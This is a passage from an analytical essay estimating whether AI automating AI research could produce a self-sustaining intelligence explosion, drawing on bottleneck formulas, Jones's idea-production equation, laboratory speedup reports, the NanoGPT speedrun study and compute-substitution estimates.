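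Under this formula, steady automation could go almost unnoticed for years. In the next table, AI takes over another tenth of the original work each year. The last column gives the total progress so far, measured in years at the speed before automation.

| Years elapsed | Share automated | Speed of research | Total progress, in years at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
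| 5 | 50% | 2 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 70% | 3.3 | 12 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 23 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 100 | 46 |

After three years, research has produced 3.6 years' worth of progress instead of 3, a difference that would be hard to see on a graph of benchmark scores. Half the progress in the table comes in the last eleven months, although the pace of automation never increases. So the public ECI could have stayed on trend through 2025 even if automation was proceeding steadily.

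This curve has the same shape as the neutron count in a subcritical pile, with the automated share in place of k, so Fermi's method should work on it. The reciprocal of the speed falls in a straight line and reaches zero when AI does all the research. If Anthropic's speed went from 1 in October 2025 to 2 in October 2026, the reciprocal fell from 1 to 0.5, and the line reaches zero in October 2027. Mowshowitz's own "naive extrapolation" also puts full automation less than a year away.

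But the date depends heavily on the measured speedup. The same line reaches zero in early 2030 if the speedup is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and in the spring of 2027 if it is 3, the top. Extending the line also assumes that the last tenth of research is as easy to automate as the first, but AI has so far taken over mainly coding and experiments with a fixed goal, while people still make most of the choices.

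Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses the next step in a research session. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20 per cent of the time.

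In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

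Anthropic responds that choosing research directions may matter less than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and big new ideas are years apart. Even if Claude never learned to choose well, people could spend nearly all their time on direction and leave the rest to Claude. The formula supports this up to a point. Automating everything else would make research at most 20 times as fast if choosing is 5 per cent of the work, but only about 3 times as fast if it is 30 per cent.

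### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

In September 2026, Naam agreed that AI was already helping to improve itself. He distinguished AI that makes researchers more productive, which exists, from AI that improves itself without people, and distinguished both from runaway self-improvement. He estimated that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

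Much of Naam's case rests on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they managed 80 per cent success without help would take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks of about three hours, and Naam's extrapolation to GPT-6 Astra gives 11 hours. He concludes that real research is at least ten times harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest, though he admits that the tasks are not the same.

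An 86 per cent success rate is a serious problem for an AI that has to work alone. If it does ten such tasks in a row, each depending on the last, and nobody catches its mistakes, it has about a 22 per cent chance of succeeding at all ten. Research that takes a person months contains thousands of tasks. But with a researcher watching, the same AI needs help with one or two tasks in ten, so it can speed up a laboratory considerably even if it is nowhere near able to run one. Naam's figures are good evidence about autonomy, but little evidence of how much faster people work with such a system.

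Naam also reports that, for work the agents did without help, July's results were about the same as the January-to-July average, while OpenAI says that success rates generally rose over those months. Both may be right if the agents improved mainly on tasks in which somebody corrected them.

Naam's other arguments are that research has diminishing returns and that AI progress has not yet accelerated. Later evidence has weakened the second argument. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), published on the same blog as Naam's article, cites METR's report against it. Smith notes that METR used private data and a company's own index, so readers have to guess how much to believe. That is a fair complaint, but Naam's figures on research tasks also came from a company's private data. The evidence now favours some acceleration at Anthropic, but it is still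 unclear whether there has been any across the whole industry.

### One-off speedups and self-sustaining acceleration

AI could make research 2 or even 20 times faster without leading to an explosion. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes the initial speedup, which is how much faster research goes once AI does it, from whether research then keeps getting faster. In the bottleneck formula, the speed depends only on the share of research that is automated. If AI took over half of the research and then stopped advancing into the rest, research would become twice as fast and stay at that speed.

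In Ord's equation, the same research speedup can be followed by a falling or rising growth rate, depending on r. Suppose AI is improving by 10 per cent a year when full automation makes research ten times as fast, so that growth jumps to 100 per cent a year. If r is ½, growth falls to 50 per cent two years after the jump, when AI is four times as good as it was at the jump, and to 10 per cent after 18 years, when it is a hundred times as good. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises from 100 per cent. In either case, a laboratory would have recorded the same tenfold speedup on the day of full automation, and the same data on code and agents before it.

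The one-off speedup might still be enough to produce something like a fast takeoff. Estimates of how much it would speed up software research range from 2 to 20 times, though Forethought calls them very speculative. At 20 times, five years of progress at the old speed would take three months. Whether r was above or below 1 would matter little to people during those three months, but it would matter a great deal for what came next.

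### Whether the loop has a start date

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which forecast a three-year transition, the feedback loop has no distinct starting point. Larger training runs and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of all work, including the research on algorithms and chips that improves the next systems. If AI research followed the same path, with the automated share rising evenly from 20 to 100 per cent over three years, the bottleneck formula implies that research would be twice as fast after about 13 months and ten times as fast after about 31. All further acceleration would come in the last four and a half months, so gradual automation can still end in an abrupt speedup.

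A commenter on *The AI explosion might never happen*, a LessWrong post, similarly concluded from Davidson's model that takeoff is almost certain to be fast if human-level AI arrives in the 2020s, and that its speed is much more uncertain if human-level AI arrives later. The commenter, who worked at OpenAI, said that early tools such as ChatGPT were already speeding up research there, "barely, but noticeably". The commenter also suspected that the process would not end at 100 per cent automation, because a superhuman AI doing all the research should get more done than a human-level AI doing all of it.

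On the opposite view, the loop closes only when AI does everything. A picture that Davidson himself uses in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* shows why this view is appealing. The number of people behind the biggest advances in AI today may be in the double digits, and once an AI can do what they do, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Until then, every important decision has to wait for one of the same few dozen people, however much code the agents write. In the formula, a human still sets the limit at 99 per cent and stops doing so only at 100 per cent.

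Forethought gives two reasons why the last step is unlikely to be extremely sudden. Research consists of varied tasks, which AI will take over at different times, and each cycle of the feedback loop takes time because training a leading model takes about three months. Waiting for experiments and training runs would also slow down millions of AI copies. Forethought therefore treats the change as a period rather than a single event, and defines it using elasticities. The period begins when adding 1 per cent more AI workers speeds up research a tenth as much as adding 1 per cent more human workers would, and ends when it speeds up research nine tenths as much. Forethought says these cut-offs are arbitrary and thinks the time between them could be anything from months to decades.

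The laboratories' records fit the gradual picture better. Anthropic found a speedup while Claude was doing none of its research alone, which would not be expected if nothing changed until AI did everything. Before METR had these figures, its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the argument in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thinks the November findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". People in the industry had begun to talk this way earlier. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and Jack Clark of Anthropic as saying that the takeoff towards fully automated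 research is happening.

The claim that the loop has not properly started is now hard to defend, at least for Anthropic. It was a reasonable description of 2024, when progress accelerated for other reasons. Defenders of fast takeoff can instead argue that the loop has started but is still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and none of these records contradicts that. The records also give gradualists some support. Christiano predicted that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research while people were still involved, which is roughly what METR describes. He also expected the next doublings to follow quickly.

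How much warning the next stage gives depends on how many cycles of the loop it contains. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. It also found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At about three months per cycle, a transition that lasted another year would contain four cycles. That is much closer to the two that would give hardly any warning in the pile comparison than to the twenty that would give plenty.

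## The return to research, estimated from human work

The laboratories' records show that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but not whether the feedback loop could sustain itself if AI did all the research. Economists can estimate this in advance from the decades when people did the work, by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year in two industries, but research effort doubles each year in one and grows fivefold in the other. Their graphs of progress look the same, but the second industry needs a much larger increase in effort for the same gains, so it is less likely to keep accelerating once nobody adds effort from outside.

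### Ideas get harder to find

The comparison rests on Charles Jones's equation. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed for a given capability halves, and L is research effort. The exponent λ again accounts for duplicated work, and β for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. If β is 0.4, the same researchers improve efficiency about a quarter more slowly, in percentage terms, after it doubles.

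A well-known earlier model in effect set β to zero, which implied that a country with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that the record of industrial economies contradicts predictions of this kind.

In 2020 Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that the number of researchers was rising substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while the productivity of each researcher fell sharply. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. The best-known case is computer chips, where transistor density doubled about every two years for decades, or about 35 per cent growth a year. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

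The same pattern holds for the US economy as a whole. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses data collected by Bloom and his co-authors to calculate that productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Over that period, effort rose nearly 30-fold and productivity about 2.5-fold. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about what such data show, despite intense debate.

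### Dividing one growth rate by the other

On a balanced growth path, each quantity grows at its own constant rate. If the growth rate of A is constant, the right-hand side of the equation must be constant too, so L^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. When effort grows by 10 per cent a year, L^λ grows by about λ × 10 per cent. In the same way, A^β grows by β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

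λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of efficiency

and therefore

λ ÷ β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

This ratio is the return to research. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4 it is 1.5, so effort growing by 10 per cent a year supports efficiency growing by 15 per cent. If efficiency grew faster than that, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would outpace the growth in effort, and efficiency growth would slow again. If efficiency grew more slowly, its growth would pick up.

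The two exponents are hard to measure, but the return can be calculated from the two growth rates alone. For the US economy, it is about 0.27 (1.41 divided by 5.15). For chips, research effort rose 18-fold over about four decades, or roughly 7 per cent a year, which gives a return of about 5. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the returns differ by a factor of almost twenty. Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, which is compatible with a return well above 1. It therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, although people sometimes cite the work of Bloom and colleagues as evidence against one.

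A return estimated from human research carries over to automated research only if automation leaves λ and β unchanged.

### Published rates of algorithmic progress

Efficiency and effort in AI grow so quickly that it is easier to count doublings than percentages. The return is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so efficiency doubles once for each doubling of effort, and the return is 1.

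They took the efficiency figure from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. They also list other estimates. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put pretraining progress at a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put progress in the whole process of building a model at a factor of 3.5 a year, and Ho (2026) puts it at a factor of 10.

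| Estimate | Efficiency rises each year by a factor of | Doublings a year | Return if effort triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.5 | 1.32 | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.58 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.81 | 1.1 |
| Ho | 10 | 3.32 | 2.1 |

The published rates therefore give returns both above and below 1, as does the range of uncertainty in a single estimate. Epoch AI's analysis found that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If effort tripled each year, the ends of that interval would give returns of 1.5 and 0.5. Gundlach and colleagues also found that small models progressed by a factor of only 1.5 a year, which would give a return of about 0.4.

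The growth of effort is less certain than it looks in the table. By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They combine such figures by weighting each input by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company that spends well will shift money between staff and chips until an extra dollar adds as much to research in either. The shares then show how much a 1 per cent increase in each input adds to research.

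By one estimate, salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model. If that share holds for research as a whole, research effort grew about 2.8-fold a year if staff doubled and 3.2-fold if staff tripled, so a tripling of effort is a reasonable middle figure. But if only people count as research effort, and their number doubled each year, the same tripling of efficiency implies a return of 1.6.

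### Why the threshold is 1

After full automation, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory that measures progress in papers. The laboratory starts with enough chips to run one AI, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. The table shows how long each doubling takes, depending on how many more papers it needs than the previous doubling.

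| Papers needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 2 months | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 times as many | 2 months | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2 months | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Research gets harder in all three rows. In the top row, the difficulty grows faster than the number of AI researchers, so progress slows. In the bottom row, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and in theory efficiency goes to infinity after eight months. Ord's condition for acceleration, λ > β, gives the same threshold.

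Progress could be fast at first even with a return below 1. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the return is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings together raise efficiency about 30-fold in a little under a year. With a return of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

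The threshold of 1 also depends on research effort growing in proportion to efficiency. If doubling efficiency raised research effort by only half a doubling (about 41%), the return would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

### Estimates from other software

Language models have a short history, so researchers have also estimated the return for older kinds of software. Erdil and colleagues did this for four fields for which they had only an average rate of progress over the whole period. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

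One average is not enough to determine the exponents in Jones's equation. The estimate therefore starts with a wide range of possible returns, with a 90 per cent probability that the return is between 0.03 and 37. It then gives more weight to the values that make the observed progress likely.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Central estimate of the return | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
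| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error. Its row measures how little practice the AI needs, rather than how little computing. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be met at once, and linear programming finds the best plan within limits such as a budget.

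All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above it, and the SAT figure is weakly supported. It comes from a study that concluded that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined that conclusion with the traditional two-year doubling time for chips. Computer vision is closer to today's AI and has better data. Its return is probably above 1, though the estimate depends on whether the number of authors is a good measure of effort.

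The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers run many tests on proposed changes and regularly measure how well the program plays. Erdil and his co-authors used 255 measurements from 2013 to 2024 to work out how much computing each improvement saved, and they measured effort by the number of tests per day. They found a return of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

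Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests a return of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. Division is reliable when both rates have settled, and Stockfish's had not. In 2020, for example, its efficiency jumped when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. A young project with many easy improvements left can also improve faster than its effort would sustain in the long run, and dividing the rates then overstates the return.

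This is a serious problem for the figures on language models, which all come from dividing one rate by another. An error as large as the one for Stockfish would reduce even the highest return in the table of published rates from 2.1 to about 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues defend the method by arguing that algorithmic progress in AI has been smooth and steady. That makes a large error less likely, but a few years of steady growth do not prove that the two rates have settled.

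### Forethought's estimate for language models

Erdil and colleagues give no estimate for language models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report, say that preliminary internal work at Epoch AI suggests a return at least as high as for computer vision. They also made a much broader comparison, covering many types of algorithm. The median improvement on large problems was 28 per cent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7 per cent a year. That gives a return of 4, which they say should be treated with particular caution.

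Most of these figures measure the computing needed to train a model, but the threshold of 1 depends on how many copies of a trained model the chips can run. Eth and Davidson expect training efficiency and running efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates. They cite an informal estimate that the cost of running a language model of given quality has halved every 3.6 months since late 2021. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for part of that fall, so Eth and Davidson estimate that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months.

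They then raise their estimate of the return for two reasons. Improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, multiply the gains from better training algorithms and might raise the return by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which measures of efficiency partly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is therefore between 1 and 4. For a fixed stock of chips, they reduce this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power for their experiments.

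Eth and Davidson have good reasons for each adjustment, but they chose the sizes mostly by judgement. Two possible doublings and a halving affect the result more than the difference between the estimates for computer vision and chess does. The final range is centred on 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it does little to show whether software progress would speed up or slow down.

### Weaknesses in the data

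Jones's equation has three unknown numbers, λ, β and δ, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of efficiency over time, and more if progress is irregular. For most kinds of software, researchers have only a starting measurement, a final one and the average rate of change between them. Erdil and colleagues also assume that Jones's equation is right when they estimate their ranges, and they can't test that assumption with a single average.

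Effort is even harder to measure than efficiency. For computer chess, it could mean the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Using it therefore gives a lower estimate of the return. A count of people also leaves out the chips they use for experiments. If those chips drove much of the progress, dividing efficiency by the number of researchers wrongly attributes gains from hardware to people.

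Progress can also affect research effort. Stockfish's developers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly, which would make the tests look more productive than they are. Erdil and his co-authors looked for a way to correct for this but found none. In the US data, they could not confirm that research effort affects productivity. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that extra researchers slow progress. They do not believe this, but they conclude that anyone who thinks more researchers raised US productivity must have reasons other than these data.

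The 67 yearly figures in the US series are worth only about three independent ones for telling λ and β apart, because productivity and research effort both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. If both had grown at perfectly constant rates, even a thousand years of data would reveal only the ratio of the two exponents. To separate them, researchers would need periods in which effort rose or fell sharply while ideas were about as hard to find as before. Other methods have not produced agreement. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of the two exponents in equations of this type, ranging from 0.1 to 0.85 for one and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the other.

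The ratio shows whether automated progress would speed up, but not by how much. Suppose λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6 in one field, and λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2 in another. Both have a return of 1.5 and could have had the same history of steady progress. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, progress would become about eight times as fast in the first field but only twice as fast in the second.

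## Whether that return holds when AI does the research

A return measured on human researchers can predict the return on automated research only if AI effort works like human effort. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume this. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and the chips for experiments into one quantity of research effort, and assume that all of it acts on existing algorithms in the same way. An hour of AI work is then equivalent to a fixed amount of human work, and ideas get harder to find at the same rate whether humans or AI are looking for them.

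The assumption would fail if AI could find only some of the ideas that people find, though better AI might fix that. It would also fail if progress needed experiments and training runs that a fixed stock of chips couldn't run. The shortage of chips would hold back even an AI as good as the best human researcher.

### People and agents on the same problem

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In *Expenditure horizon*, METR (2026) used the contest to compare what people and AI agents achieve for the same money.

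To estimate the cost of human progress, METR asked two prolific contributors how long six of their records had taken. The six took about 142 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed, and together made training 9.8 per cent faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had a Claude model estimate the hours behind every record. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with known hours, and after correcting for this METR got about 16 hours for each 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, a 1 per cent speed-up costs about $2,500.

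The true number of hours per record is probably higher. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR did not count. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours would more than double the average of 24 per record. METR also left out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

METR then gave six AI models a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days trying to beat it. The agents worked without human help and had 32 chips for experiments. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so METR re-ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement. GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent.

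At $2,500 for each 1 per cent, people would have cut it by about 4 per cent for $10,000. But the agents made their first gains cheaply, so they were ahead at small budgets. METR calls the budget at which people catch up the "expenditure horizon", and it depends heavily on what human progress costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 per cent speed-up | Budget at which people catch up with Opus 4.8 | Budget at which people catch up with GPT-5.5 |
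|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Cunningham and colleagues write that the agents' performance roughly plateaus in the low thousands of dollars per run, but METR itself says that the newer models kept finding improvements into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of the budget adding about the same speed-up. Even by METR's description, returns fall steeply. If going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds a quarter of a per cent, the next quarter of a per cent costs another $2,000 and the one after that another $4,000.

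People showed no such decline. Each 1 per cent cut in training time took them about the same effort as the time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This implies that β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find in Jones's equation, is roughly zero, though METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. Applying the return estimated from the human record to these agents would have greatly overstated their progress.

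The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas good enough to adopt, and particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. But the maintainer also called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings.

The comparison is rough. The human figure averages many people's work over more than a year, while each agent curve comes from a single run, so luck could explain the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, whereas the human figure covers only labour. METR attributes much of that spending to its own set-up and thinks a cheaper one would not change the horizons dramatically. The starting record also included some improvements by earlier AI systems, which left fewer easy ones to find.

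METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on progress in NanoGPT. This is compatible with its later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, because people and AI work together at Anthropic.

### The apple-picking model

A few months before the NanoGPT study, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) proposed an explanation for this pattern in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare an AI agent to a robot that can reach only the lower branches of an apple tree. The robot picks those branches quickly and cheaply, and may find apples that people have missed. People are slower but can reach the whole tree.

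apples left = q × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − q) × e^(−hx)

Here q is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x is spending on people and y is spending on the agent. People find apples at rate h and the agent finds them at rate a. Only people reduce the term that starts with 1 − q. The table uses invented values, in which the agent can reach 30 per cent of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as people do (q = 0.3, h = 0.1, a = 1).

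| Budget | Apples picked with people alone | Apples picked with the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 26% | 29% |
| 4 | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 63% | 30% |

People outperform the agent once the budget exceeds about 3.4. If a company had already spent 3 on the agent, spending another 3 on it would add only about 1.4 percentage points, while another 3 spent on people would add 19. So running an agent once may be worth a week of a researcher's time, but running it twice will not produce two weeks' worth of progress, and AI effort can't simply be added to human effort as if they were the same.

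With these numbers, the best plan is to spend the first 1.35 or so on the agent and the rest on people. From then on, people pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per unit of spending as they would have without the agent, so the agent gives research a one-off jump but no lasting increase in speed. In the usual models of automated research, where AI multiplies human researchers or replaces them, the higher speed lasts.

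A more capable agent can find improvements that earlier agents couldn't, which causes another jump. If companies release new agents often, the jumps may blend into what looks like a smooth trend. Cunningham and Shetty think the process could sustain itself if each doubling of the agents' ability let them more than double the ability of the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many improvements lie just beyond those the agents can find now, and nobody can count these yet.

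Their examples are mixed. In the NanoGPT contest, people invented Muon, a training method that cut training time by 21 per cent and that developers have since used in much larger models. Two improvements by AI systems cut it by about 1 per cent each. But on a similar problem, Andrej Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these changes when he worked on the program himself. He did not consider them groundbreaking, but he said they were real improvements.

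The model leaves out AI that helps people work faster. It also treats the tree as fixed, although a human discovery may put new apples within the agent's reach.

### Research without a score

On NanoGPT, an agent has a number to improve, but other research requires somebody to decide which hypotheses to test and what evidence would settle the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

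The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They started with much the same ideas as the human authors, but tested them on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems for reviews and never got an acceptance in dozens of rounds. They mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats.

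The agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent. Doubling the budget for agents like these would probably produce the same rejected papers, so their effort can't be counted like that of human researchers.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and his co-authors repeated the test on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. AI-written papers had passed blind peer review before, at a workshop in 2025 and, with some human help, at a main conference. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

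Agents do much better when research has a clear score. Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat its human baseline in an automated search of NanoGPT settings (listed by Kirgis and colleagues). Anthropic's agents likewise outdid two researchers at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. METR (2026) points out, in a note on metrics of model ability, that if an agent were worth the same amount of human time on every task, people could predict its performance on a new task without testing it. On this evidence, an agent's worth varies far too much from task to task for that.

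As long as some tasks need people, those people limit the whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that simply adding human and AI effort gives the most that research capacity could ever be. The human tasks set a further ceiling:

capacity ≤ L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ, which is below 1 here, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks. If σ is 0, as in the bottleneck formula, the ceiling equals the work of 1,000 researchers. If σ is 0.5, it equals the work of 10,000. Adding a million AI researchers would not raise either ceiling.

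### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Suppose AI could do every research task as well as a person. A company could then run a hundred times as many researchers, but it would have no more chips for their experiments. The gain would depend on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In the next table, researchers and compute matter equally at the start, compute stays fixed, and research effort starts at 1.

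| Researchers | Effort if elasticity is 0.5 | Effort if elasticity is 1 | Effort if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times as many | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If the elasticity is above 1, a return above 1 is still enough. If it is exactly 1, and researchers and compute matter equally, the return has to exceed 2. If it is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as research goes on. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have produced explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

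They estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If compute can easily replace researchers, the companies should have bought much more of it per employee. The companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because new methods may need testing on models nearly as big as the company's best one. If a company has ten times as much compute per researcher but its models also take ten times as much compute to train, each researcher can run only as many of these experiments as before. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies' spending still shifted away from wages. This suggests that they could not replace experiments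 with more researchers. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The same 27 yearly observations therefore support either a possible software explosion or almost no chance of one, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of large experiments. Raw compute may be the right measure if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. METR's NanoGPT contributors could do this, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But their model trains in under two minutes, while a company working on leading models may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows whether a new method works.

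Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption in effect keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10 per cent for final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it. The higher elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

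AI companies could collect better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that work best at scale

Training compute could limit progress in another way. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They replaced the modern parts of a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to Transformers from an older network type called the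 LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test still gave a total gain of less than 100 times.

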